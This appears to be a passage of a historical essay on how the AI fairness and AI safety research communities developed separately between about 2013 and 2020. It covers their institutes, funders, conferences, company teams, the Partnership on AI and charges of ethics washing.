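Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab for 14 months, was much harsher in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame argued that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, or restrict and ban it, and that companies prefer the first two. In Ochigame's view, academic talk of "ethical AI" helped companies by making bias look like a technical fault. Microsoft,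 for example, lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring bias tests for facial recognition, while San Francisco and other cities were banning their own agencies from using it.

Ochigame named both New York institutes, Data & Society and AI Now. Data & Society started with money from Microsoft. AI Now was co-founded by a Microsoft researcher and received some of its funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The fund's first director, Tim Hwang, had previously led Google's public policy work on AI. Dwork told Ochigame that Microsoft's managers had encouraged her fairness research because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems".

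Most of Ochigame's first-hand evidence came from the Media Lab. Its director, Joi Ito, complained privately that an industry alliance, the Partnership on AI, watered down criticism of bail software, but the lab stayed in the alliance. Ochigame listed the New York institutes' funders and employers but gave no example of a company changing the institutes' research. Ochigame conceded that some work on AI ethics was "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences.

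AI Now's published advice is the best argument in its defence. Under Ochigame's classification, an institute captured by industry would be expected to recommend voluntary principles and bias tests. Whittaker and colleagues instead demanded strict legal limits, and a year later Crawford and colleagues demanded bans. The 2018 report lists the founders' posts at Google and Microsoft on its title page and criticises both companies for their government contracts. Whittaker also helped organise protests inside Google.

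This defence is weaker for 2017, when companies could accept most of the institute's advice. Published reports also cannot show which subjects researchers avoided. The most detailed company case in the 2018 report concerns Amazon, where neither founder worked. In an ACLU test, Amazon's facial recognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. But Whittaker and colleagues also criticised a university for considering emotion-reading software built on tools from Microsoft, one founder's employer.

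In its statement, Data & Society treats dependence on donors as a risk to its integrity. Since January 2020, its policy has been to refuse anonymous gifts and money from donors who might appear to influence its work. It also publishes its accounts and lists everyone who has given more than $10,000. When the institute issued the statement, boyd still worked at Microsoft Research.

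## Research institutes for AI safety

AI safety had institutes years before Data & Society or AI Now opened, but in 2013 they were tiny, and few computer scientists took them seriously. Over the next four years the field gained famous supporters, a first round of research grants and two university centres. Its organisers did much of their work at private meetings, which a few fairness researchers attended.

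### MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

MIRI continued the mathematical research it had chosen in 2013. One problem it studied was how a machine could safely replace itself with a smarter version. Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, so it has to argue that all the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will also act only on proofs. But this assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent proof system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. The machine therefore can't prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does.

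Two projects listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* took opposite approaches to this problem. Ramana Kumar planned to program small models of some proposed workarounds. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought such proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions and were "not proving much at all". Steunebrink wanted machines to make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that worked in practice.

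The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied a wider range of topics. Its director, Nick Bostrom, published a widely read book on superintelligence in 2014. Owain Evans worked there on how a machine could learn what people want from their behavior. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. A system built on this assumption would wrongly infer that someone who keeps putting off a tax return doesn't want to finish it.

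The grants were small, and the institutes supported one another. Grace (2015) announced in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FHI had given $8,700 and the Future of Life Institute $49,310 to a project on when human-level AI might arrive. Together, the grants would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

One way into the field was rationality training, which teaches people to notice and correct errors in their own thinking. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality planned a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, arguing that even very intelligent people have biases that could distort their judgement about alignment. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, proposed a summer programme for exceptionally gifted high school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, with two classes on AI's effects on society. Neither programme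 was aimed at lawyers or social scientists. Because the teachers already had firm views about alignment, it would be hard to tell whether students had improved their judgement or just adopted their teachers' opinions.

### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made AI safety far better known. It launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists a panel on synthetic biology, genetics, automation, autonomous weapons and long-term AI, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, became the institute's president. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (CSER, 2014) names Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as one of the institute's five founding members. Tallinn had also co-founded CSER, the existential risk centre in Cambridge,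 England.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), all three founders of DeepMind were on the scientific organising committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could publish a participant's remarks without permission. They wanted a candid discussion, but these rules also kept outside critics from following it.

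The programme gave three hours each to economics, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Ryan Calo gave the opening talk on law. Most of the legal questions on the programme were about autonomous machines and who was liable for them. For example, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, manufacturers could still expect 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. No question on the programme was about the kind of harm Barocas and Selbst described, in which hiring software works as intended and still excludes people unfairly.

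DeepMind's founders and heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the open letter that followed the meeting. Their signatures helped persuade Elon Musk, who had spoken in San Juan, to promise $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said. CSER (2015), which had Musk as an adviser, said that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

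### What the 2015 grants paid for

Nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million. Musk supplied most of the money. The remaining $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism that had made AI risk one of its priorities in March.

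Musk's share of the first round was $6 million, and the institute had to spend it in equal parts over three years, so projects lasting only one or two years would have left some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution solved this problem and also paid for projects that the institute would otherwise have rejected. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

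The table sorts all 37 grants by main subject, although several could fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | Grants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, values and ethics | 8 | Building systems that consider rights and promises as well as consequences |
| Reliability, verification and security | 8 | Systems that act cautiously in situations their designers never considered |
| Control of very advanced or interacting systems | 6 | Models of a machine that lets its programmers correct it |
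| Law, policy, economics and research ethics | 6 | Keeping autonomous weapons under human control |
| Forecasting and setting priorities | 4 | The steps by which people might build superintelligence |
| Training and meetings | 4 | A Washington summit on AI and the future of work |
| Explaining decisions | 1 | Robots that answer questions about their actions |

No project summary mentions discrimination between social groups. The closest projects dealt with liability and explanation. Peter Asaro, of the New School, received $116,974 to study who should be responsible for harm caused by autonomous machines, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*. Manuela Veloso, of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted robots to explain their choices so that people could correct them. Such explanations would help a robot's user, but a defendant with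 a COMPAS score needs an explanation they can use to challenge the people who rely on the software. Michael Wooldridge, of Oxford, planned a code of ethics for AI researchers, drawing on medicine's experience.

Benjamin Rubinstein's project included credit scoring in a list of systems that people have an incentive to cheat, and he wanted to protect such systems from manipulation. A fairness researcher studying credit scoring would have asked whether the scores were unfair to borrowers.

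Applicants had little reason to propose research on discrimination. The institute published its call for proposals together with Russell and colleagues' research priorities, which covered privacy and liability but not discrimination. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they weren't sure what research was eligible. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any fairness researchers applied.

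More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom to create a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy. Bostrom argued that safety strategies might take decades to put in place, so people had to develop them before broadly superhuman AI became feasible. Many of the other projects had small budgets. Open Philanthropy was surprised that a number of three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. Prompted by its expert reviewers, the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this advice might partly explain why some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and why the winners did relatively little work on deep learning. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was already behind much of AI's recent progress.

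After a year and a half, the researchers had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others promising. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Open Philanthropy's review is frank but not independent, because Dewey had helped run the grant round.

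Crawford complained in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars, partly referring to these grants. Crawford was right about the money, but it would not necessarily have gone to fairness research otherwise. Musk donated in response to a letter about the future of AI, and two years later the donors behind the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative promised $27 million. Tegmark was also worried about distraction. When the institute announced the grants, in the same week as a new *Terminator* film, Tegmark said the trouble with killer-robot stories was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

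The institute had no paid staff when it organised the grants. It now has more than 35 full-time employees. FHI closed in 2024, and MIRI, which used to work on mathematics, now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

### New centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with a grant of just over $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and could recruit graduate students in one of the world's leading computer science departments.

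The centre mainly studied how machines could learn what people want, which Russell had already researched with one of the 2015 grants. A machine that learns by observing people has to account for their limitations as well as their habits. Russell pointed out, for example, that it shouldn't conclude that people don't care about cancer because they haven't cured it. The machine also has limits, since it must decide when to stop computing and act. The same group produced *The Off-Switch Game*.

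Anca Dragan, one of Russell's colleagues at the centre, was in the same department as Moritz Hardt, which probably made it easier for them to write their FAT* papers together. But most pairs of colleagues in the two fields never co-wrote anything.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge that October, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in many subjects, gave it £10 million. The philosopher Huw Price, another co-founder of CSER, was its academic director.

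Leverhulme was the main exception to the separation because its researchers studied both present and future effects of AI from the start. One early project dealt with alignment, and another, led by the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, dealt with trust and transparency, including whether people could understand and rely on automated decisions. The Leverhulme grant was for studying AI's opportunities and risks in both the short and the long term, so researchers could get funding without having to choose between preventing a catastrophe, the concern of MIRI's supporters, and understanding what AI was doing to society, the concern of AI Now's.

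The centre still had stronger connections to the safety community. Price, Weller and the centre's executive director, Stephen Cave, all attended the Future of Life Institute's next big conference, but only Weller helped to run FAT*. Belfield, an associate fellow of the centre, later described fairness and safety groups as parts of a single AI community. That view may have been easier to hold in Cambridge than in New York, where AI Now had no comparable programme on alignment.

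### Who went to Asilomar

The next big conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) describes two days of workshops for grant recipients, followed by two and a half days with a larger group. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reported 150 participants.

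The organisers invited some people who disagreed with them. Andrew Ng, a critic of fears about killer robots, spoke about automation and jobs. Crawford, who had called talk of superintelligence a distraction seven months earlier, joined a panel on AI and law with Calo and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, was on the policy panel. That morning's topic in the programme was how people could make legal systems, treaties and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient".

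The meeting produced the Asilomar principles. The organisers published talks only with the speaker's approval, so the public record can't show whether anyone proposed a principle on discrimination that failed to win enough support.

The Future of Life Institute's later work concentrated on more advanced systems. Its *Our history* lists a second grant programme in 2018, to keep artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial, and a conference on "Beneficial AGI" in Puerto Rico in January 2019, the same month that FAT* met in Atlanta.

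### People on both sides

Only two people, Calo and Weller, appear in the published lists of names for both Asilomar and the first FAT* conference, in 2018. Conn names 156 people in the Asilomar group photograph or in a list of those missing from it, and ACM FAccT lists 65 organisers and reviewers for the 2018 conference. Calo and Weller are also the only people from Asilomar on ACM FAccT's much longer committee list for 2019.

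AI Now had a stronger connection, since both its founders went to Asilomar. But none of the four advisory board members NYU Tandon named at AI Now's launch is on the Asilomar list, and neither are the founders' eight co-authors on the 2018 report (Whittaker et al.).

| Person | At Asilomar | In the fairness community |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Calo | Gave an opening talk and joined the law panel | Chaired a FAT* track on law in 2018 and 2019 |
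| Kate Crawford | Joined the law panel | Co-founded AI Now |
| Adrian Weller | Spoke about a grant project on AI systems that police other AI systems | Reviewed papers for FAT* in 2018 and chaired a track in 2019 |
| Meredith Whittaker | Attended, but isn't on the programme | Co-founded AI Now |

Calo and Weller had also been in Puerto Rico in 2015, so their contact with the safety community was more than a single visit.

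Links within each community were closer. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who edited AI Now's 2017 report, reviewed papers for FAT* in 2018, and Jason Schultz of AI Now helped organise it. In the safety community, the Asilomar programme lists Andrew Critch under both Russell's centre and MIRI, Jan Leike under FHI and DeepMind, and Viktoriya Krakovna under DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute.

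Some of the fairness community's funders also knew the safety researchers. Reid Hoffman, one of the two largest donors to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, spoke at Asilomar, and Tim Hwang, the initiative's first director, also attended. Prominent people on the two sides had therefore met before AI Now opened and before FAT* became a conference, so a lack of contact can't by itself explain why the communities stayed separate.

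The count has several limits. The Asilomar list leaves one person in the photograph unnamed, omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk, and doesn't show who declined an invitation. The FAT* lists cover organisers and reviewers but not the audience, which may have included some safety researchers. The FAT* committees also date from one and two years after Asilomar, by which time people's interests could have changed. The comparison also leaves out authors, because it includes only people who ran the conference or AI Now, so Dragan, who was on a panel at Asilomar, doesn't appear in the table.

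## Ethics and safety teams inside technology companies

Some technology companies employed both fairness and safety researchers, but there is little sign that sharing an employer brought the two communities together. This suggests that they did not stay apart only because their members worked in different places. Google and DeepMind had separate teams, Microsoft was best known for its fairness research, and OpenAI had a safety team but no fairness team.

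These were the main teams, with staff numbers where anyone published them:

| Company | Team | Place in the company | Size | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ethical AI | Part of the Google Brain laboratory | About 12 in 2020 | Model Cards, which describe where an algorithm works well or badly |
| DeepMind | Technical safety | Part of the research staff | | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
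| DeepMind | Ethics & Society | A separate research unit | 8 in October 2017 | A public session on bias and autonomous weapons |
| Microsoft | FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) | Part of Microsoft Research | | Datasheets for Datasets, a way to document training data |
| Microsoft | Aether | A committee advising senior executives | | Advice on sensitive uses of AI |
| OpenAI | Safety | One of three main areas, with capabilities and policy | Part of a staff of about 100 in 2019 | Training software from people's judgements |

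### Google

Google Brain had safety researchers first. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked there when they published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. Amodei soon left for OpenAI, where two of their co-authors also worked. Google's People + AI Research group instead designed tools to help developers and users understand machine learning.

Margaret Mitchell left Microsoft for Google in 2016 to work on fairness full-time. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Google had just published its first paper on the subject, after months of internal debate about whether to discuss discrimination in public. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly because they were a cheerful subject, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers.

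Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Mitchell to manage them. In Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, credits Mitchell's persistence and denies that Google was "feeling particularly magnanimous". Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, who worked under Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. They persuaded executives to let them hire social scientists as well as computer scientists. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that 300 people applied and the team hired two.

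The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when referring to an engineer. A team member quietly raised this with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Google's cloud computing division adopted Model Cards to show customers how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images. The team also helped persuade Google to give up some revenue from face recognition. Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any purpose, including police work, while Google launched a service that recognised only public figures and offered it only to media companies it had vetted.

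Other requests met resistance. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study data from Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, to find out whether skin tone affected how well its technology detected pedestrians and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes. Either community could have taken on this project, since a car that fails to detect someone in a wheelchair is both unsafe and unfair. Waymo's employees asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour, and meetings dragged on for months before the team could go ahead. Waymo told Bloomberg that it wanted any conclusions to be reliable.

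There is little evidence that the Ethical AI team worked with Brain's safety researchers. After a 2016 conference, Gebru had written on Facebook that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about "machines taking over the world". Other groups at Google inundated her team with requests, and she said one of its challenges was finding time to look ahead instead of always dealing with urgent problems.

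### Microsoft

Microsoft's researchers helped build the fairness community from the start. Hanna Wallach, of its New York laboratory, spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014. In Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, she warned that a pattern that holds on average across a large dataset may not hold for smaller groups within it. Kate Crawford and danah boyd also worked for Microsoft Research, as did Gebru for about a year before she moved to Google.

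Microsoft kept its research division fairly isolated from the rest of the business, which gave researchers unusual freedom. Gebru could include the company's software in *Gender Shades*, the study of face analysis, without giving her bosses much warning. According to Simonite, a product manager questioned her about it, but nothing worse happened. The laboratory put a newspaper story about the study on its home page. Mitchell's team, by contrast, worked closely with product groups and had to negotiate with them.

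Aether brought ethical questions closer to Microsoft's executives. Microsoft and Google also created internal reviews that they said would reject unethical cloud computing deals. The reviews were private, so outsiders couldn't easily tell how strict they were.

### DeepMind

DeepMind already had a technical safety team when it opened its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, after a controversy over its use of patients' records. The unit had eight staff and planned to triple in size within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, ran the unit with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant.

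Few institutions in either community had as mixed a set of influences as DeepMind Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, praised Julia Angwin's work on racism in criminal justice software and an article by Crawford and Calo on AI's social effects. The group also took advice from outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres.

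DeepMind's ethics unit and safety team described their aims in the same words. The company's review of the year, *2017* (2017), gives the safety team's purpose as keeping future systems under "meaningful human control". Legassick and Harding's announcement of the ethics unit had started from the premise that all AI applications should remain under such control. But neither announcement describes a joint project, and the phrase covers two separate problems. A safety researcher might try to design a machine that does not resist being switched off, while someone studying military ethics might ask whether a soldier has enough time and information to overrule a weapon.

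In 2017, safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI jointly published a way to train a program by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour, so that nobody had to write the objective as a formula. For DeepMind's researchers, sharing methods and goals with a competitor's safety researchers seems to have mattered more than sharing an employer with an ethics unit.

### OpenAI and its Charter

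OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Its funders committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. One of the funders, Reid Hoffman, later helped fund fairness research too. Because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, the founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

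They also wanted to spread AI widely. The copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted that day, calls for AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Spreading a dangerous technology makes it harder to control, and Open Philanthropy (2017) initially disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on broad distribution because it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. It still gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance.

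In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made four commitments:

- **Broadly distributed benefits:** to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.
- **Long-term safety:** to do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt it.
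- **Technical leadership:** to stay at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
- **Cooperation:** to work with other institutions and share research, though it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

As part of its long-term safety commitment, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

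OpenAI's Charter does not contain the words "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination". The promise of benefits for all comes nearest to these ideas, but humanity as a whole can gain while one group loses. The promise not to concentrate power is closer to AI Now's concerns, although AI Now was worried about the power that technology companies already had. OpenAI expected AI to have broad social effects before AGI, but it planned to lead only in areas that matched its mission and expertise.

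Those priorities were older than the Charter. OpenAI had predicted on an earlier mission page, when it had 60 researchers and engineers, that the first AGIs would have a far greater impact than any earlier AI. By March 2019 it had about 100 staff in capabilities, safety and policy, according to OpenAI (2019). That month it announced a new company that could raise billions of dollars and would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Investors and employees had to agree that the Charter came before their financial interests.

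### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Each had a representative on its ten-member board, according to Fortune (2016). The companies wanted it to improve public understanding of AI and recommend good practice. Data & Society was among the many other organisations that joined in 2017. It saw "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" around AI and hoped that research on real settings would add clarity (Data & Society, 2017). Bostrom calls the founding encouraging in Partnership on AI's *About Us*, where the president of the Association for Computing Machinery also welcomes it.

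Few organisations had support from both communities, but the Partnership divided the subject much as they did. After a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and surveys of its members, it formed three working groups, according to AI Matters (2018). One studied jobs and the economy. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* names the leaders of the other two:

| Working group | Co-chairs | Main concern |
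|---|---|---|
| Safety-Critical AI | Peter Eckersley, Electronic Frontier Foundation; Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Using AI safely where mistakes could be dangerous |
| Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI | Edward Felten, Princeton; Verity Harding, DeepMind | Hidden bias in data, and systems that can't explain their conclusions |

Felten had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, so the second group had a direct link to the fairness community. The safety group was harder to assign to either community. Its charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), covers near-term problems in medicine, transport and computer security, and the longer-term question of how to make more capable systems trustworthy. It also covers who defines "safe" and how users and regulators should influence that decision, questions a fairness researcher could have raised.

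Separate groups were practical, since the three had more than 150 members in total and one meeting could not usefully cover every danger of AI. But a question such as whether Waymo's cars could detect people in wheelchairs would not have clearly belonged to any one group.

### Did companies use ethics to avoid regulation?

In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He thought they were funding academic debate to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar charge that December in The Intercept, in the attack on "ethical AI" that also named the New York institutes. Ochigame saw two tools for finding bias, Facebook's Fairness Flow and IBM's AI Fairness 360, as part of the same effort. Both were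 announced in 2018, as scandals multiplied.

Ochigame's most detailed case concerns the Partnership on AI and a California law that replaced cash bail and expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opposed risk scores altogether, because arrests and convictions are poor evidence of how people behave. The draft statement instead set minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly, such as checking the data and training the users. One colleague objected that the draft made the problem look solvable with better data.

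The staff then added that many experts believed nobody could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame dismissed this as a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the Partnership's major companies sold software that produced such scores. But that also weakens the charge, since the companies had little money at stake in the statement. They may still have wanted a precedent for mild rules that would help them with face recognition, a much larger market. Ochigame's colleague complained that nonprofits had no power in the Partnership. By then nonprofits had six board seats, though the companies' dues paid for much of the Partnership's work.

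Ochigame attended a private meeting in January 2019 at which Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, talked with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership. According to Ochigame, they discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

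Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a committee of Congress in April 2018 that exposing bias usually led companies to fix their systems. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) said research that exposed bias provided checks and balances "without the need for hard laws". Clark also praised AI Now for working with communities that automated decisions were likely to affect. Later that year, AI Now's researchers asked for strict legal limits. Clark didn't oppose all government action. He thought agreed norms could become templates for law and wanted an agency to measure AI's progress. But his testimony is a clear example of a company using fairness research as a reason to delay binding rules.

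### The case for staying inside

Researchers who joined companies argued that they could change products from within. Mitchell told Bloomberg that she expected to face discrimination at Google, but that she needed "to be in it with people" to make a meaningful difference to AI. Gebru also used publication to press for change. When managers ignored her, she said, a paper could attract attention outside Google and lead to changes inside it.

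The fixes to Smart Reply and the limits on face recognition show that internal teams could change products. But a company can make sincere improvements and still cite them when it lobbies against a ban, so these examples don't refute Ochigame's argument. A harder test of these teams is how managers respond when research threatens an important product.

In November 2020, a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, or remove the names of its Google authors. Google used one such model in its search engine. Dean said that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors hadn't allowed enough time for approval. Gebru asked Google to explain who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that she would arrange to leave if it didn't. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired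 her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents.

Belfield had argued earlier in 2020 that AI specialists could bargain with their employers because they were scarce and in high demand. That bargaining power did not protect Gebru and Mitchell, two of the best-known people in the field. Gebru said managers had watered down her team's results before. She did not conclude that companies should employ no ethics researchers, but she wanted outside oversight of companies and laws to protect whistleblowers. She warned that without such protection, researchers could end up doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, which covers up problems without changing anything.

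### Did safety teams face the same charge?

Critics seldom accused safety teams of ethics washing in these years, and Ochigame focused on work about bias and fairness. One likely reason is that hardly any legislature was considering limits on AGI, while cities and states were already considering limits on face recognition and risk scores, so companies could gain by proposing milder rules.

Safety teams could help a company's reputation by making the development of very powerful AI look responsible. Open Philanthropy made its own case for working from within. If transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It therefore bought a role in a laboratory whose main work was making AI more capable, and hoped to encourage alignment research there. It also expected safety research at a leading laboratory to gain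 legitimacy.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were unusually close. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and planned to check whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Some people who worried about AI risk later came to believe OpenAI had done more harm than good, and questioned the grant. Accusations of "safetywashing" eventually became common.

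Outsiders had less evidence for judging safety teams than ethics teams. Anyone could check whether Smart Reply still called engineers "he", but a team preparing for systems that did not yet exist had few comparable results to show, whether its employer took the work seriously or only wanted the credit. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board's members and discussions were still secret in October 2017, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017).

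## How each community published and checked its work

Company teams kept much of their work private, so the public record of both communities is mostly what their members chose to publish. Fairness researchers mainly used conferences, journals and law reviews, and reached a wider public through journalists and policy reports. Safety researchers wrote more for one another, in technical reports and on web forums. By 2018, some of them also thought certain results might be too dangerous to publish.

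### From a news story to a journal

The argument over COMPAS appeared in most of the fairness community's outlets. It began in May 2016, when ProPublica published a news article along with its data and calculations. Northpointe published a rebuttal in July. Chouldechova presented a short version of her proof at the FAT/ML workshop that November and published a longer one in the journal *Big Data* in 2017. Dean and colleagues credit legal arguments about discrimination and ProPublica's investigation with increasing researchers' interest in fairness.

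Conference reviewers looked for a new proof or method, or a careful study, while journalists needed someone a system had harmed. Law review editors wanted an argument about legal doctrine, and publication was slow. Barocas and Selbst's article appeared in print about two years after they posted it. Students edit most American law reviews, including the one that published it, so one of the community's most influential articles never went through ordinary peer review. Neither did AI Now's annual reports, which the institute wrote for officials and the public.

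Anyone could submit a paper to FAT* (later renamed ACM FAccT), and the organizers streamed the first conference live for people who couldn't attend. But writing an acceptable paper took academic training. Someone like Glenn Rodriguez, who had fought his own COMPAS score, was more likely to speak in a tutorial than to publish.

Peer review also missed a mistake in the community's favourite dataset. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had dropped people who hadn't reoffended and whom it couldn't follow for a full two years, but had kept reoffenders from the same period. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It hardly changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held, but the reoffending rates that Chouldechova took from these records are probably too high. Reviewers seldom rebuild a dataset from the original records.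 Barenstein could do so because ProPublica had made its files public, and he posted the correction on arXiv, a free website where researchers share papers before or without peer review.

### From a forum to arXiv

One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, took a different route. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is 7, even though the digit is already fixed.

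The method treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. The prices are acceptable if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If tickets saying the next digit is 7 kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could sell one for each new digit and gain an average of about 10 cents on each, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

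MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant worked through earlier attempts on a forum MIRI ran for this kind of mathematics. In September 2016 MIRI posted the full report on arXiv, and a shorter version later passed peer review for a 2017 conference. MIRI had first "tried paranoidly to make sure" that the theory wasn't dangerous, according to board member Anna Salamon, quoted in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018).

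Other safety papers were also published without some of these steps. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "AI Safety Gridworlds" appeared on arXiv and had no later journal version, while "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at a peer-reviewed AI conference.

Soares thought academic venues rewarded the wrong thing for MIRI's purposes, because reviewers prefer results that look impressive. MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about basic concepts, and such a result often sounds obvious once stated. Soares apologised that his own papers for academic readers explained poorly what had confused him. He also often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it did the research. Outside reviewers might have helped with that, since readers who don't share an author's assumptions are more likely to ask what they are.

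### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

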